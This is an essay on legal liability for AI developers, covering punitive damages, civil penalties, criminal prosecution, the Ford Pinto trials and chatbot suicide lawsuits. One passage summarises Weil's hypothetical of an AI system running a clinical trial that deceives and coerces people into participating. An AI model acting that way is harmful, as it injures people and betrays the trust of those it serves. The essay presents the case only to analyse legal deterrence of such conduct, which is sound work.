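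These figures assume strict liability. Shavell finds that the problem is smaller under negligence, because a careful company is then not liable. In the example, the precaution would remove the entire expected payment instead of half, so the developer would take it with just over $3bn at stake, but still not with $2bn. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants V. Judgment Proof Injurers*, deny that negligence has this advantage in most cases. They also distinguish a defendant who cannot pay from one whom victims never sue, because the two situations affect people's level of care differently.

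The law could require the developer to insure itself for the full $10bn. If the premium matched the expected payout, taking the precaution would cut it from $100m to $50m, which would make the precaution worth buying. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. Otherwise the premium stays the same and the developer, whose own money is now safe, has even less reason to be careful. Shavell expects insurers to find it easier to check for a safety device than to judge how well a power company trains its nuclear operators. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently because officials feared that insured people would stop taking care. Posner notes that insurers generally refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, since a policyholder could cause the harm on purpose and keep the gain.

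The state could instead keep out companies with too few assets. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), the ideal minimum is always lower than the possible harm, because a higher minimum excludes some people whose activity is worth the risk. A chemical plant could cause millions of dollars of damage, but because accidents are rare, the expected cost may be only $100,000. A rule requiring $2m in assets would stop an owner who could easily pay that $100,000.

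An injunction or a safety regulation doesn't depend on whether the developer could pay damages. A court or regulator can order the developer to take the $30m precaution, or to stop, before anyone is hurt. But somebody with the power to act must first know about the risk, and a poorly informed order may require too little or too much. A company that obeys also doesn't pay for the risk that remains, so it may still do too much of something dangerous.

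Prison can deter people who could not pay for the harm they might cause. *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (Shavell 1985) treats it as the remedy when the fine needed to deter someone exceeds that person's assets. An executive who would not personally lose $10bn if the company failed may still fear two years in prison. But prison costs the public money and takes away the prisoner's freedom, so it makes sense to threaten it only for conduct that people can avoid. In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, everyone would obey a perfectly accurate fault rule, so nobody would go to prison. Under strict liability, some people would still cause harm, and the state would have to imprison them. Economists therefore have their own reason to require fault before imprisoning anyone.

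Posner concludes that criminal law is mainly for people who are not well off, while tort law deters the affluent. On this view, a rich company needs little criminal law for harms it can pay for, provided that courts adjust damages for the chance that it escapes liability. But whether a company is rich enough depends on the harm it might cause, and a developer with $2bn could not pay for a $10bn harm.

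### Punishment as condemnation

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965) that punishment differs from a mere penalty, such as a parking ticket, because it expresses the community's disapproval and resentment. The British philosopher Antony Duff develops this into a theory of punishment as communication, in which citizens use a criminal trial to call a fellow citizen to answer for a public wrong, and the punishment, rather like a penance, presses the offender to face up to it.

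If two developers each release a faulty model that causes $50m of loss, they owe the same compensation, even if one misread an ambiguous test result and the other understood the danger and hid it from its customers. Condemnation theory explains why only the second may deserve prosecution, and why it would still deserve it after paying every victim. Becker's theory explains this less well. He accepts that no sum could make up for murder, but treats the murderer as another offender who cannot pay enough. Most people would object to a billionaire buying the right to kill, even at a price that satisfied the victim's family.

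MacLeod (2025), in *Public Right and Humane Punishment*, defends the related idea of retribution, which holds that people should be punished only because they deserve it. In his example, a man takes a horse that he reasonably believes its owner has abandoned. The owner can sue him for the horse, because the owner's rights do not depend on what the man was thinking. But the man has not committed theft, because he did not knowingly do wrong.

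It is less clear why condemnation has to hurt, since a court could read out a solemn statement and send the offender home. Duff argues that a real burden makes the message harder to ignore and gives the offender a way to show remorse. This is more convincing for a person than for a company, which cannot feel remorse, although its directors can. Treating public disapproval as a sufficient reason to punish is also dangerous, because communities have often condemned people who did no harm.

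Condemnation and deterrence can work together. Posner points out that a fine hurts more than the same sum in damages, because a conviction carries a stigma. Coffee regards moral education as the most distinctive feature of criminal law. People obey that law partly because they think its rules are right, so he thinks legislators should be careful about what they make criminal.

### How sure should a court be?

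The costs of punishing the wrong person also explain why the criminal standard of proof is higher than the civil one. Let *C* be the cost of a wrong conviction, *A* the cost of a wrong acquittal, and *p* the probability that the defendant is guilty. If the court convicts, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it acquits, the expected cost is *p* × *A*. Convicting is better when *pA* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

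*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *A*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the same as the balance of probabilities. That suits most claims for damages, because wrongly taking $50m from a defendant is about as bad as wrongly denying $50m to a claimant.

Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a wrong conviction is ten times as bad as a wrong acquittal, courts should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. Courts using that threshold would not necessarily free ten guilty people for every innocent one they convicted, because that ratio also depends on how many defendants are guilty and how good the evidence is.

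The number ten is a moral judgment. The seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale preferred five, which gives 83%, and Benjamin Franklin preferred a hundred, which gives 99%. According to MacLeod, Hale's reasons were partly religious. He reasoned that God could still deal with a guilty person who escaped, but nobody could bring back an innocent person who had been executed.

Friedman gives an economic reason for making *C* larger in criminal cases. Mistaken damages and mistaken fines only move money from one party to another, while mistaken imprisonment takes away the prisoner's liberty and makes the public pay for the prison. His argument therefore supports a very high standard of proof for imprisoning someone but a lower one for fining a company, unless the stigma of conviction does much additional harm.

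For catastrophic risks, the formula could justify convicting a company that is probably innocent. If wrongly clearing a dangerous company were four times as bad as wrongly convicting a safe one, the threshold for conviction would fall to a 20% probability of guilt, which few people would accept. Where waiting for proof is too dangerous, injunctions and safety rules are better suited, because they can restrain a company without declaring it guilty.

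### The case against making everything a crime

If prosecution can deter where damages fail, legislators may be tempted to back every rule with it. Simons cites an estimate of 3,300 federal crimes in the United States, plus many more regulations that carry criminal penalties. Critics call this extensive use of criminal law overcriminalisation.

Critics of offences that require no guilty mind complain mainly that the state ends up punishing people who did nothing blameworthy. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap collector took spent bomb casings from an air force practice range, believing that nobody wanted them. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction for converting government property because Congress had not clearly removed the usual requirement of a guilty mind. But the court accepted that legislatures had created many offences without that requirement to protect public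 health and safety.

MacLeod blames the growth of strict-liability offences on theories that justify punishment by its results. He particularly criticises the Model Penal Code, an influential set of proposals for American states published in 1962. His criticism is only partly fair, because Victorian judges were already upholding convictions for such offences, and the Code generally reduced them to minor violations that could not lead to prison. Polinsky and Shavell also judge punishment by its results, and in their model, requiring fault is better when the penalty is prison.

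Severe penalties can also discourage useful activity. In Posner's example, a law that punished careless driving with death would make people drive far too slowly, or not at all, for fear of an accident or a wrongful conviction. A developer facing prison for any serious error might withhold a medical tool that would save more people than it harmed. When it is unclear what an offence covers, Posner thinks it may be better to make proof easier and the penalty lighter.

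Coffee also worries that criminal law will lose its moral force if legislators use it for conduct that few people consider wrong. He thinks it is too late to expect legislators to restore the boundary between crime and tort, and wants judges to do it at sentencing by distinguishing rules meant to prohibit conduct from rules meant only to put a price on it.

The loss of moral force is hard to measure, and people may be able to tell a fraud from a paperwork offence even when both are crimes. If they can, a conviction for the paperwork offence carries little stigma, and the state gains little by calling it a crime. A civil penalty could deter just as well without the expense of a criminal trial.

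### Four tests

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about any failure by an AI developer.

1. Is the activity wanted at some level? If it is, damages can make the developer pay for the harm while the useful activity continues. If the right amount is none, as with faking a safety test, the law should prohibit it.

2. Can damages reach the whole harm? This depends on how often victims would win and on how much the developer could pay. A low chance of being sued calls for higher damages or public investigation. If the possible harm exceeds the developer's assets, higher damages will not help, and the choice is between insurance, regulation, injunctions and the threat of prison for individuals.

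3. Was the actor culpably aware? Someone who knew of a serious danger and hid it deserves condemnation in a way that someone who made an honest mistake does not. The answer may differ between the company and the people who work for it. Without awareness, or at least extreme carelessness, the case for a serious criminal conviction is weak, however large the loss.

4. Does the breach matter even when nobody is hurt? If a developer skips a required test and is lucky, there is no victim to sue. Only the state is likely to respond, through a regulator's order, a civil penalty or a prosecution.

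## What lies between damages and a conviction?

English and American law have long had ways to punish a wrongdoer without a conviction. A civil jury can sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation for the loss, and a regulator can often demand a civil penalty, which is money owed to the state for breaking a rule. Punitive damages can make up for the times a wrongdoer escapes paying, and a civil penalty can apply to a breach that has hurt nobody. But a defendant can have to pay a very large sum under either one without the protections of a criminal trial, and judges have repeatedly had to decide what limits to set on each.

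### How judges confined punitive damages

In 1763 government messengers searched the house of John Wilkes, a member of Parliament whose paper, the *North Briton*, had attacked the king's ministers. They used a general warrant, which did not name a suspect. Wilkes sued, and his lawyer argued that small damages would not stop such searches. In *Wilkes v Wood*, Chief Justice Pratt told the jury that damages could also serve "as a punishment to the guilty", and the jury awarded £1,000. In *Huckle v Money*, a printer won £300 because the messengers had held him for about six hours, during which they fed him beefsteaks and beer. Pratt thought that £20 might have covered the injury itself, but upheld the award.

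Two centuries later, the House of Lords cut the practice back in *Rookes v Barnard* (1964). Douglas Rookes, a draughtsman at the airline BOAC, had left his trade union and then lost his job because union members threatened to strike. The trial judge had told the jury that it could award exemplary damages, the English name for punitive damages. Lord Devlin thought that such awards confused the functions of civil and criminal law, but the precedents were too firm for the judges to abolish the awards altogether. He confined them to two situations, plus any that Parliament authorises. One is oppressive, arbitrary or unconstitutional conduct by government servants. The other is wrongdoing by someone who has calculated that the profit may well exceed the compensation, because the law must sometimes teach a wrongdoer "that tort does not pay".

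Devlin picked these situations partly because criminal law generally did not cover them, while the state could usually prosecute an assault. He wanted restraint even in these situations, because some juries had punished defendants more heavily than a criminal court would have. In his view, a jury should award more than compensation only if the compensation is too small to punish and deter. The claimant must also be a victim of the conduct, because otherwise the award would be an absurd windfall.

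The House of Lords applied the profit rule in *Cassell v Broome* (1972), where a publisher had gone ahead with a book after warnings that it libelled a naval officer. The Lords upheld the exemplary damages, which made up £25,000 of the £40,000 judgment. In *Kuddus v Chief Constable of Leicestershire Constabulary* (2001), they held that exemplary damages are not limited to torts for which courts had awarded them before 1964, so a novel claim against an AI developer could qualify. A developer that carelessly released a faulty model would not owe exemplary damages in England, but one that expected to earn more from the model than it would have to pay its victims might.

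American juries have more freedom to award punitive damages. Most states allow them for malicious or reckless conduct, though many require clear and convincing evidence. In *Browning-Ferris* (1989), which vLex's *Punitive Damages* summarises, a jury awarded $51,146 in actual damages and $6m in punitive damages, about 117 times as much. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution's ban on excessive fines does not apply to punitive damages in private suits. It later held that the guarantee of due process does limit them.

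*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) put rough numbers on that limit. An insurer had refused to settle claims against a driver, assured him that his assets were safe, and left him facing a judgment far larger than his policy covered. Utah's highest court approved $145m in punitive damages on $1m of compensation. The US Supreme Court reversed, saying that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional. It suggested that four times the compensation might be close to the limit, and that when the compensation is substantial, punitive damages equal to it might be the most allowed. The Court left room for higher multiples when a particularly bad act causes only a small economic loss. Utah's court then reduced the punitive damages to about $9m.

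In *Exxon v. Baker* (2008), a case about the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the Court cut punitive damages from $2.5bn to $507.5m, the same amount as the compensation. This one-to-one limit is a rule of federal maritime law, and the Court set it for reckless conduct that was neither malicious nor driven mainly by profit.

These multiples allow some correction for wrongdoers who escape liability. If victims win one time in five, punitive damages need to be four times the compensation. If they win one time in twenty, the multiple rises to nineteen, which the Supreme Court would probably find excessive.

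### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil, an American law professor, proposes using punitive damages to address the risk of disasters so large that nobody could pay for the harm afterwards. If a smaller, related harm revealed such a risk, the developer would have to pay for having taken it, even if no human had been malicious or reckless.

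In his main example, an AI system running a clinical trial has trouble recruiting patients, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. Some fall ill and sue. The developer presumably believed that the system was safe to release, and could not have been confident that it would fail in such a limited way. In Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), the award to each plaintiff is

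*S* = *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub> ÷ *C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub> ÷ *E*<sub>A</sub>)

*N* is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the system. The first fraction is the plaintiff's share of all the harm that courts can compensate. The second measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected with the catastrophic risk. *E*<sub>P</sub> is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only 10%.

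Suppose the release carries a one in 100,000 chance of a $50 trillion disaster, which makes *N* $500m. Also suppose that the system deceives ten patients, who lose $1m each, and that a billing error costs ten hospitals $1m each. Precautions against deception would do much more to prevent the disaster than precautions against billing errors.

| Term | Meaning | One patient | One hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
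| *N* | Expected harm too large to compensate | $500m | $500m |
| *C*<sub>P</sub> | This plaintiff's compensation | $1m | $1m |
| *C*<sub>T</sub> | All compensable harm | $20m | $20m |
| *E*<sub>P</sub> | Connection between this injury and the catastrophic risk | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| *E*<sub>A</sub> | Average connection | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *S* | Punitive damages | $45m | $5m |

The twenty awards total $500m. If the developer had fixed only the billing error, it would not have had to compensate the hospitals, but the patients' awards would have risen to $50m each, leaving the total unchanged. To reduce that total, it would have to make the disaster less likely. However, a developer that eliminated every compensable harm would pay nothing for whatever catastrophic risk remained.

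The total matches the risk only if some compensable harm was certain to occur. If the chance of such harm was one in ten, a developer facing a $500m award would expect to pay only $50m. Setting *C*<sub>T</sub> at the harm expected on release, here $2m, corrects this by making every award ten times larger. Weil defines *C*<sub>T</sub> as expected harm but suggests that juries could estimate the harm the system actually did, which would make the developer pay too little.

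Causation is difficult to prove in any single case. A patient must first win an ordinary claim, so one who might have fallen ill anyway may get nothing. Even if the patient wins, the punitive award depends on a connection between the deception and a disaster that never happened. Weil would have evaluators estimate, for each route to catastrophe, how likely the system is to be able to take it and how likely it would be to do so if able. Juries would choose a figure from the range of reasonable estimates. But lowering the estimated chance of disaster from one in 100,000 to one in 100 million would cut the patient's award from $45m to $45,000. Experts can easily disagree by that much about an event with no precedent, and this is the most serious weakness of the proposal.

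The constitutional ratios would also restrict the award. A cap of nine times the compensation would limit each patient to $9m in punitive damages, and the developer would pay $140m of the $500m. Weil's supporters could point to *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10m in punitive damages on a $19,000 loss, partly because the scheme could have cost the plaintiff far more. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court explained that the potential harm has to be harm to the plaintiff, and a $50 trillion disaster would fall almost entirely on other people. Weil also suggests that the authorities announce in advance that such awards are available, which would address the Court's concern about fair notice but not its concern about the size of the awards.

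In *Paradigms Lost*, Coffee (1992) objects more generally to punitive damages because they let a jury decide after the event that conduct should not have happened at all, which he thinks only a legislature has the authority to do. The objection has less force here, because under Coffee's own theory a payment no larger than the social cost of an activity is a price, even when it exceeds the plaintiff's loss. In England, Weil's proposal would still need an Act of Parliament, since an honest mistake fits neither of Devlin's situations.

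Insolvency is a problem here too. If eight billion lives are valued at $10m each, a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction is an expected loss of $80bn, and a one-in-10,000 chance is an expected loss of $8 trillion, more than any developer could pay. In a talk announced by Harvard College (2026), Weil proposes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes adding catastrophe bonds where ordinary insurance runs out. Investors in such a bond put up money in advance, collect interest, and lose their capital if a specified disaster occurs. However, some American states forbid insurance against punitive damages, so legislatures might have to change that rule first.

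In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence claims against AI developers but concludes that liability after the event is not enough, and that governments urgently need rules that apply before anyone is hurt. Regulators usually enforce such rules with civil penalties.

### Civil penalties as a third category

*State Intervention and the Civil Offense* traces penalties that mix civil and criminal features well back into the nineteenth century, and links their later growth to the spread of regulation. Mann (1992), in *Punitive Civil Sanctions*, treats them as a "middleground" between civil and criminal law. They punish, as criminal law does, but the state imposes them through civil procedure. Mann accuses the US Supreme Court of using legal fictions to describe these penalties as something other than punishment, so that defendants do not get the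 protections punishment would require.

Mann wants larger and more frequent civil penalties, so that the state can keep criminal law for the worst conduct. He also wants a separate procedure for them that gives defendants more protection than an ordinary civil case, because he expects more unfairness as the penalties get larger. Zimring replied in *Multiple Middlegrounds Between Civil and Criminal Law* (1992) that there are three kinds of middle ground, not one. If he is right, a single procedure may not suit them all.

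The UK's Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008 comes close to Mann's idea. It allows ministers to give regulators civil powers over offences that previously led either to prosecution or to no action. A regulator can impose a fixed penalty for a minor breach or a variable one for a more serious breach, and can order a company to stop an activity or repair the damage. It can also accept a company's binding promise to put things right.

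Before imposing a fixed or variable penalty under the Act, the regulator must be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard of proof, that the company committed the offence. The company can appeal to a tribunal. A company that has received a variable penalty cannot also be convicted of that offence. The money goes to the Treasury, so a regulator does not profit from its own decisions. Proof to the criminal standard is expensive, and the Water (Special Measures) Act 2025 allows a lower standard to be introduced for some penalties on water companies.

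### When a civil penalty counts as criminal

If courts always accepted a legislature's description of a punishment as civil, the legislature could avoid every protection in criminal procedure. Courts therefore examine whether the punishment is in fact criminal, but European judges are much more willing than American ones to look past the label.

The European Court of Human Rights set out how it decides whether a case is criminal in *Engel v Netherlands* (1976), which concerned military discipline. The court asks how national law classifies the offence, what sort of offence it really is, and how severe a penalty the person risked. The national classification is only a starting point, and either of the other two can be enough to make a case criminal. Some of the soldiers had faced months in a disciplinary unit, so they were entitled to a fair criminal trial. In *Öztürk v Germany* (1984) the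 court reached the same conclusion about a traffic fine of 60 marks, because the fine was meant to punish and deter.

Even when a penalty counts as criminal, not every protection applies in full. In *Jussila v Finland* (2006) the court held that the protections can apply less strictly outside the core of criminal law, and allowed a tax surcharge without an oral hearing. In *Menarini v Italy* (2011) it accepted a €6m fine imposed by a competition authority, because judges could fully review the decision afterwards.

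In the United States, *Kennedy v. Mendoza-Martinez* (1963) concerned a law that stripped citizenship from people who left the country to avoid military service. The Supreme Court found the law punitive and listed seven considerations:

- whether the sanction restrains the person;
- whether history treats it as punishment;
- whether it requires a guilty mind;
- whether it serves retribution and deterrence;
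- whether the conduct is already a crime;
- whether the sanction has another purpose;
- whether it is excessive for that purpose.

*Hudson v. United States* (1997) made it hard to prove that a civil sanction is really a criminal punishment. A federal banking regulator had fined three bankers and barred them from the industry, and prosecutors then charged them over the same loans. The bankers argued that this was double jeopardy. The Court rejected the argument, holding that Congress had intended the sanctions to be civil and that only "the clearest proof" could override that intention. It did not regard fines and industry bans as traditional forms of punishment, and it accepted that a civil sanction may aim to deter.

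American judges are stricter when courts both write the rules and punish the breach. In *United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), reported by Punch and Jurists, the Supreme Court treated $52m of the contempt fines against a striking union as criminal, so the union was entitled to a jury.

Even a civil penalty may require a jury, because the Seventh Amendment protects jury trial in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had used an in-house judge to impose a $300,000 penalty on a hedge-fund manager for fraud. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that he was entitled to a jury, because the penalty was meant to punish and deter and the claim closely resembled common-law fraud.

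The Court limited the effect of that decision on June 4, 2026. The Federal Communications Commission had issued penalty orders of more than $100m against AT&T and Verizon after outsiders obtained customers' location data. According to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026), appeals courts had disagreed on whether the orders breached the right to a jury. The Court ruled eight to one for the regulator, in what the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) calls a significant sequel to *Jarkesy*. Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* notes that the Court relied partly on the companies' statutory right to a jury before the penalties could be enforced.

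Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) explains that an agency may find a company liable and assess a penalty without a jury if the duty to pay begins only after a fresh jury trial. Justice Thomas, dissenting, objected that the carriers had paid because they believed in good faith that they had to.

### A penalty of 3% of turnover

Suppose a legislature lets a regulator impose a penalty of up to 3% of annual turnover on a developer that skips a required safety test or misreports the result. The statute calls the penalty civil and does not require a guilty mind. A developer with $40bn in turnover could owe $1.2bn. The EU's AI Act uses the same percentage for general-purpose models.

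| Test | Likely result | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Engel* | Criminal, because the penalty is severe and meant to punish and deter | The developer is presumed innocent, and a court must be able to review the whole decision |
| *Mendoza-Martinez* and *Hudson* | Civil, because of the label, the absence of a guilty mind and the fact that only money is at stake | The civil standard of proof is enough, and a prosecution could follow |
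| *Jarkesy* and *FCC v. AT&T* | A jury right for a fraudulent report, but less clearly for a missed test | The regulator can assess the penalty first, if nothing is due until after a jury trial |

An American developer could also invoke the ban on excessive fines, since the penalty would go to the state. The developer would have to show that the penalty was grossly disproportionate to the breach.

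Coffee would compare the penalty with the social cost. If skipping the test created a 1% chance of $10bn in harm, the expected cost was $100m, and a $1.2bn penalty looks like punishment. But if the regulator catches only one such breach in twelve, $1.2bn is a price, because the average payment per breach then equals the expected harm. Coffee would ideally require a jury and an independent judge for any penalty above the social cost. A penalty set as a percentage of turnover depends on the company's size, not on the danger. A start-up with $20m in turnover would owe at most $600,000 for the same false report about an equally dangerous model.

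### What is lost without a prosecution

Defendants fare worst when the regulator is also the judge. Coffee cites a study of 62 cases before the Securities and Exchange Commission's in-house judges, who upheld the agency in 58. Careful selection of cases may partly explain that result, but Coffee expects agencies to send their weaker cases down the civil route, where proof is easier. An agency can also apply pressure before any hearing, and a later right to a jury is of little use to a company that cannot hold out until trial. A law firm accused of misconduct in the American savings-bank crisis settled for $41m soon after a regulator froze its assets.

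A civil penalty carries less public condemnation than a conviction. Coffee refers to limited evidence that people learn which conduct is criminal by seeing what the state punishes. If developers that falsify safety tests face only civil penalties, the public and the industry may come to regard falsification as a business expense.

In return, the state gets speed and expertise. White-collar investigations often take more than a year to produce a charge, and a jury has to learn what a model evaluation is. A specialist regulator can judge whether a test was adequate and order a better one while the model is still in use. Coffee thinks agencies will choose civil penalties only if they are cheaper or quicker than prosecution, because a criminal case brings more publicity and deters more. Mann's extra safeguards would therefore weaken the main reason for using civil penalties. Coffee would keep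 civil procedure simple for moderate penalties and cap criminal fines for technical offences below the civil penalties.

More civil penalties do not guarantee fewer prosecutions either. Prosecutors find many regulatory offences while investigating something else, and after a fruitless two-year fraud inquiry they may be tempted to charge a technical breach to justify the effort. The 2008 Act deals with part of this problem by ruling out a conviction after a variable penalty. Markel's *Retributive Damages* suggests a similar rule, under which a court would credit punitive damages against any later criminal punishment.

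The exchange is a good one for a late report or an inadequate test, because few people would think the developer deserved a conviction anyway. It works poorly when executives knowingly hide a dangerous result, because the state would give up condemnation where it is most deserved and the shareholders would pay for the executives' lie.

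## When is a defective AI product a matter for damages, and when for prosecution?

The Ford Pinto, a small, cheap American car of the 1970s, is one of the few products whose design has led to both a civil and a criminal jury trial. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a collision from behind could push it onto protruding bolts. A California jury ordered Ford to pay damages after one fire, and an Indiana jury acquitted the company of homicide after another.

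### One design, two juries

In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it. The tank burst and the Pinto caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns. Her passenger, thirteen-year-old Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned but survived.

In *Grimshaw v Ford Motor Co.*, the jury had to decide whether the car's design was defective and whether the defect had caused the plaintiffs' injuries. To award punitive damages, it also had to find that Ford had consciously disregarded its customers' safety. The plaintiffs had to prove each point only on the balance of probabilities, although California now requires clear and convincing evidence for punitive damages.

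The jury heard that prototypes had failed crash tests at 21 miles an hour, and that changes costing $15.30 a car would have protected the fuel tank at 34 to 38. In 1978 the jury awarded Grimshaw $2.5m in compensation and $125m in punitive damages, and Gray's family about $560,000 in compensation. The trial judge reduced the punitive damages to $3.5m, which Grimshaw accepted to avoid a new trial. An appeal court upheld the reduced award in 1981.

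In August 1978 a van hit a Ford Pinto from behind on an Indiana highway, and three teenage girls died in the fire. A county prosecutor charged Ford with reckless homicide. To convict, the jury had to find beyond a reasonable doubt that Ford had consciously and unjustifiably disregarded the harm that might result, and had departed substantially from acceptable standards.

The jury could not convict Ford simply for designing the car, because the relevant law was newer than the car. It had to decide whether Ford had been reckless in failing to warn owners or repair their cars during the 41 days before the crash. Ford had announced a recall that June and argued that it was working as fast as it could. It also argued that a van hitting other small cars at that speed would have set them on fire. The judge excluded many of Ford's internal documents from evidence. In March 1980 the jury acquitted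 Ford.

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers to criminal liability for generative AI, concludes from *State v Ford* that prosecutors can charge a company over a danger it knew about, but must meet a high standard. The Indiana jury had to be much surer than the California jury, saw less of the evidence and could consider only 41 days of Ford's conduct. The required state of mind does not explain the different results, because the California jury also had to find conscious disregard before it could punish Ford.

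A conviction would have cost Ford at most $30,000, less than a hundredth of the punitive damages it owed Grimshaw. The Indiana prosecution therefore offered public condemnation, but the fine would have added very little deterrence.

### How the civil rules apply to a chatbot

Someone injured by a chatbot can sue its developer for negligence. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung observe that developers already owe a duty of reasonable care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk of physical injury or property damage. Courts usually treat a breach of the industry's own safety practices as strong evidence of negligence, but following regulations does not usually prove that a company took reasonable care.

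One way to judge reasonable care is to compare what a precaution costs with the harm it prevents. If a chatbot's medical answers cause $40m of harm a year and a $2m filter would reduce that to $10m, a developer that leaves out the filter is negligent. If it installs the filter, it normally owes nothing for the remaining $10m.

The claimant may also be able to sue under product liability, which covers three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect makes one item different from the rest, and the maker is strictly liable for it. A design defect affects the whole product line, as with the Ford Pinto's fuel tank. The third kind is the lack of an adequate warning. Ramakrishnan thinks a badly behaved model usually has a design defect, because the flaw is in the model that everybody uses.

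In California a claimant can prove a design defect by showing the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This weighing resembles negligence, except that the maker has the burden of proof. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore describe product liability as a mixture of strict and negligence-like rules that varies from state to state.

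All this depends on whether a chatbot is a product. American courts have mostly held that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical object such as a car. They have also refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court held that product liability covered the printed book but not the information in it. A chatbot's advice resembles the encyclopedia's text, but the developer also chooses how the chatbot behaves, for example whether it ends a dangerous conversation.

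### *Garcia* and *Raine*

*Garcia v Character Technologies* was the first major ruling on this question. Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had links with the company and its founders.

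In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the "ideas or expressions" within it. Futurism reports that the companies also argued that the chatbot's words were speech, but Conway found that they had not explained why.

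The wrongful death, negligence and product liability claims went ahead. MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reports that Conway dismissed a claim for intentionally inflicting emotional distress because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough. So a company's conduct may support a negligence claim without amounting to an intentional wrong.

Conway also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly assisted. Google employees had allegedly warned in 2021 that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words, and the judge thought this could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the judge could not yet consider what Google had done about the warning. Such a general concern would be weak evidence in a criminal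 trial. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases, so a jury or an appeal court is unlikely to test the ruling.

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and the case is still pending. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* makes strict liability and negligence claims over the chatbot's design and lack of warnings. It alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to a week to launch the model a day before a Google release, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled staff who wanted more time. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports a further allegation that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm.

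OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back several years. The Raines will need to show that he would probably have lived if the chatbot had behaved differently, which may be harder than showing that the design was faulty.

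In January 2026 a judge grouped *Raine* with similar Californian cases, 13 in all (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By December 1 there were 33 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product liability. Eight state attorneys general also brought civil suits against OpenAI in October. Their main complaint, Bernard and Hendrix explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that the company made unfounded claims about safety.

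### Negligence or strict liability?

If the families lose the argument over products, negligence will be their main route, and academics disagree about whether it is good enough. Ramakrishnan defends it, while Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, prefers strict liability for many AI harms. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophes.

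Ramakrishnan's main worry about strict liability is that developers receive only part of the benefit their models create. To see why this matters, we can compare two medical chatbots whose developers have installed the filter, one that greatly benefits people other than its developer and one that hardly benefits them.

| Per year | Large outside benefit | Small outside benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
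| Developer's profit before the filter and any damages | $8m | $8m |
| Benefit to everyone else | $60m | $1m |
| Cost of the filter | $2m | $2m |
| Harm that remains | $10m | $10m |
| Net benefit to society | $56m | –$3m |
| Developer's profit under negligence | $6m | $6m |
| Developer's profit under strict liability | –$4m | –$4m |

Under strict liability, the developer withdraws both chatbots, even though society would be much better off keeping the one with the large outside benefit. Under negligence, the developer keeps both, even though the other chatbot does more harm than good.

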